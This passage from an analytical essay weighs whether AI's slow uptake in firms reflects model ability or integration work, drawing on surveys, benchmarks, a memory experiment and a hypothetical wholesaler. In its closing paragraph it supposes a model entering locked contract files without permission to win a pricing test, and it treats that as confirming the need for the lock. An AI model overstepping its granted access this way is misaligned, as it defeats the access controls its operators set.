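General chatbots did better in the same study, where 40% of organizations had deployed one. Many custom tools ran on the same kinds of model as the chatbots, so the difference is probably due partly to tooling, though the study held the chatbots to a lower standard. Asking firms why their pilots failed doesn't separate $I$ from $C$. The custom tools may have failed to adapt because their builders hadn't given them a memory or because the models made poor use of one, and the study can't show which.

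Employment figures from 2026 show that firms have mostly not replaced people with AI, which both sides would expect. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% had done so because of AI they had put to use. Federal Reserve economists found that employment of software engineers was still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a firm that dismisses experienced staff loses the tacit knowledge that lets people use AI well. If they are right, the executives who cut staff early may have made it harder for their firms to integrate AI.

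Most firms get a new model, new tools and more practice in the same few months, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the model. Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own staff's work come closer to changing only the model. Newer models did far better than earlier ones, but on different tasks, so this is only rough evidence of a large $C$.

Benchmarks make it easier to hold other factors constant. In the benchmark set at an invented bank, giving Claude Opus 4.5 the right documents improved its results less than switching to later models that still had to search for them, though the change in grading may explain some of the difference. On freelance projects, which need little organizational context, better models also improved results far more than extra time and software did. These findings favor the view that the limit lies in the model. But benchmarks take only a few hours, so they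 leave out the slow reorganization of companies that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

A better model can be useful right away, without anyone redesigning a workflow. In the comments on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, the writer of Gwern.net describes looking for artists to design decorative initial letters, and expecting this to take thousands of dollars and months of correspondence. When image generators became good enough, the writer stopped looking that same night. But this was a personal project that needed no knowledge of an organization, and the writer could judge the result at a glance and had no colleagues to persuade.

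### When the model does the integrating

Several people who replied to the steam-engine essay think AI will differ from earlier technologies because it can do the work of integrating itself, whereas an electric motor could not rearrange the factory around itself. One suggests treating integration as a number of hours of skilled engineering. If AI can supply those hours, integration might take months or a few years instead of the decades it took for earlier technologies.

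This makes it hard to separate $I$ from $C$. Suppose the wholesaler buys a newer model, and in its first week the model writes a program that separates the Canadian shipments from real sales, sets up a file of customer preferences, and drafts a form that salespeople can fill in after each call. The report is now correct every month, although the firm itself replaced only the model and the model made the other changes.

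One way to tell whether the limit lay in the model or in its integration is to run the old model with the new program and files. If it also produces correct reports, the remaining limit was an integration problem, and the newer model only did the engineering. If it fails again, the work needs the newer model's ability every month. The memory experiment with Mistral Large made a similar swap. Mistral Large did much better with Claude Sonnet 5's rules than with its own, so part of what the stronger model contributed remained in the notes, even if some of those notes amounted to answers.

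Tools can even stand in for a skill that seems to need practice. Replying to Patel's saxophone comparison, Mowshowitz said he was confident that, with enough work, he could write a program to make a robot play the instrument essentially perfectly. The language model still couldn't play, but that wouldn't matter to an employer who only wanted the music. A separate program trained on recorded calls and payment histories would be the equivalent for the salesperson's ear. The wholesaler has probably had too few bankrupt customers to train one, but a credit agency might have plenty.

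*Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines the process continuing from one release to the next. A future Claude 5 has a window of a million tokens, and its tasks take up about half of it. Each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes, and the model does ten tasks a day, so the notes fill the other half after

$$\frac{500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

Around then, Claude 5.1 is released, takes over the notes, and starts to improve and compress them. Half of the improvement in performance might come from the notes and half from the new weights, and the employer would have little reason to distinguish the two.

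Current systems have not reached that point. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* gives the example of Claude's memory, which may lead the model to end an answer about fruit flies by relating them to the user's job search.

For now, people do much of the work of fitting models to businesses. OpenAI sends what it calls forward-deployed engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they also work directly with farmers on tools that give pesticide advice. Someone who thinks the limit lies in integration can point out that these engineers make the model more useful without changing it. Patel could answer that the engineers are doing the learning that the model doesn't do, whereas a new accountant learns the business without an engineer's help. Both descriptions are accurate. The wholesaler is unlikely to get such an engineer, so for a firm of its size it matters more whether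 the model can do this work itself.

Even a model that could do all the engineering would need somebody to give it access to the contract files. If it got in without permission, it would quote the restaurant chain the right price for twelve fryers and score well on the test, but it would also confirm that the finance department had good reason to lock the files.
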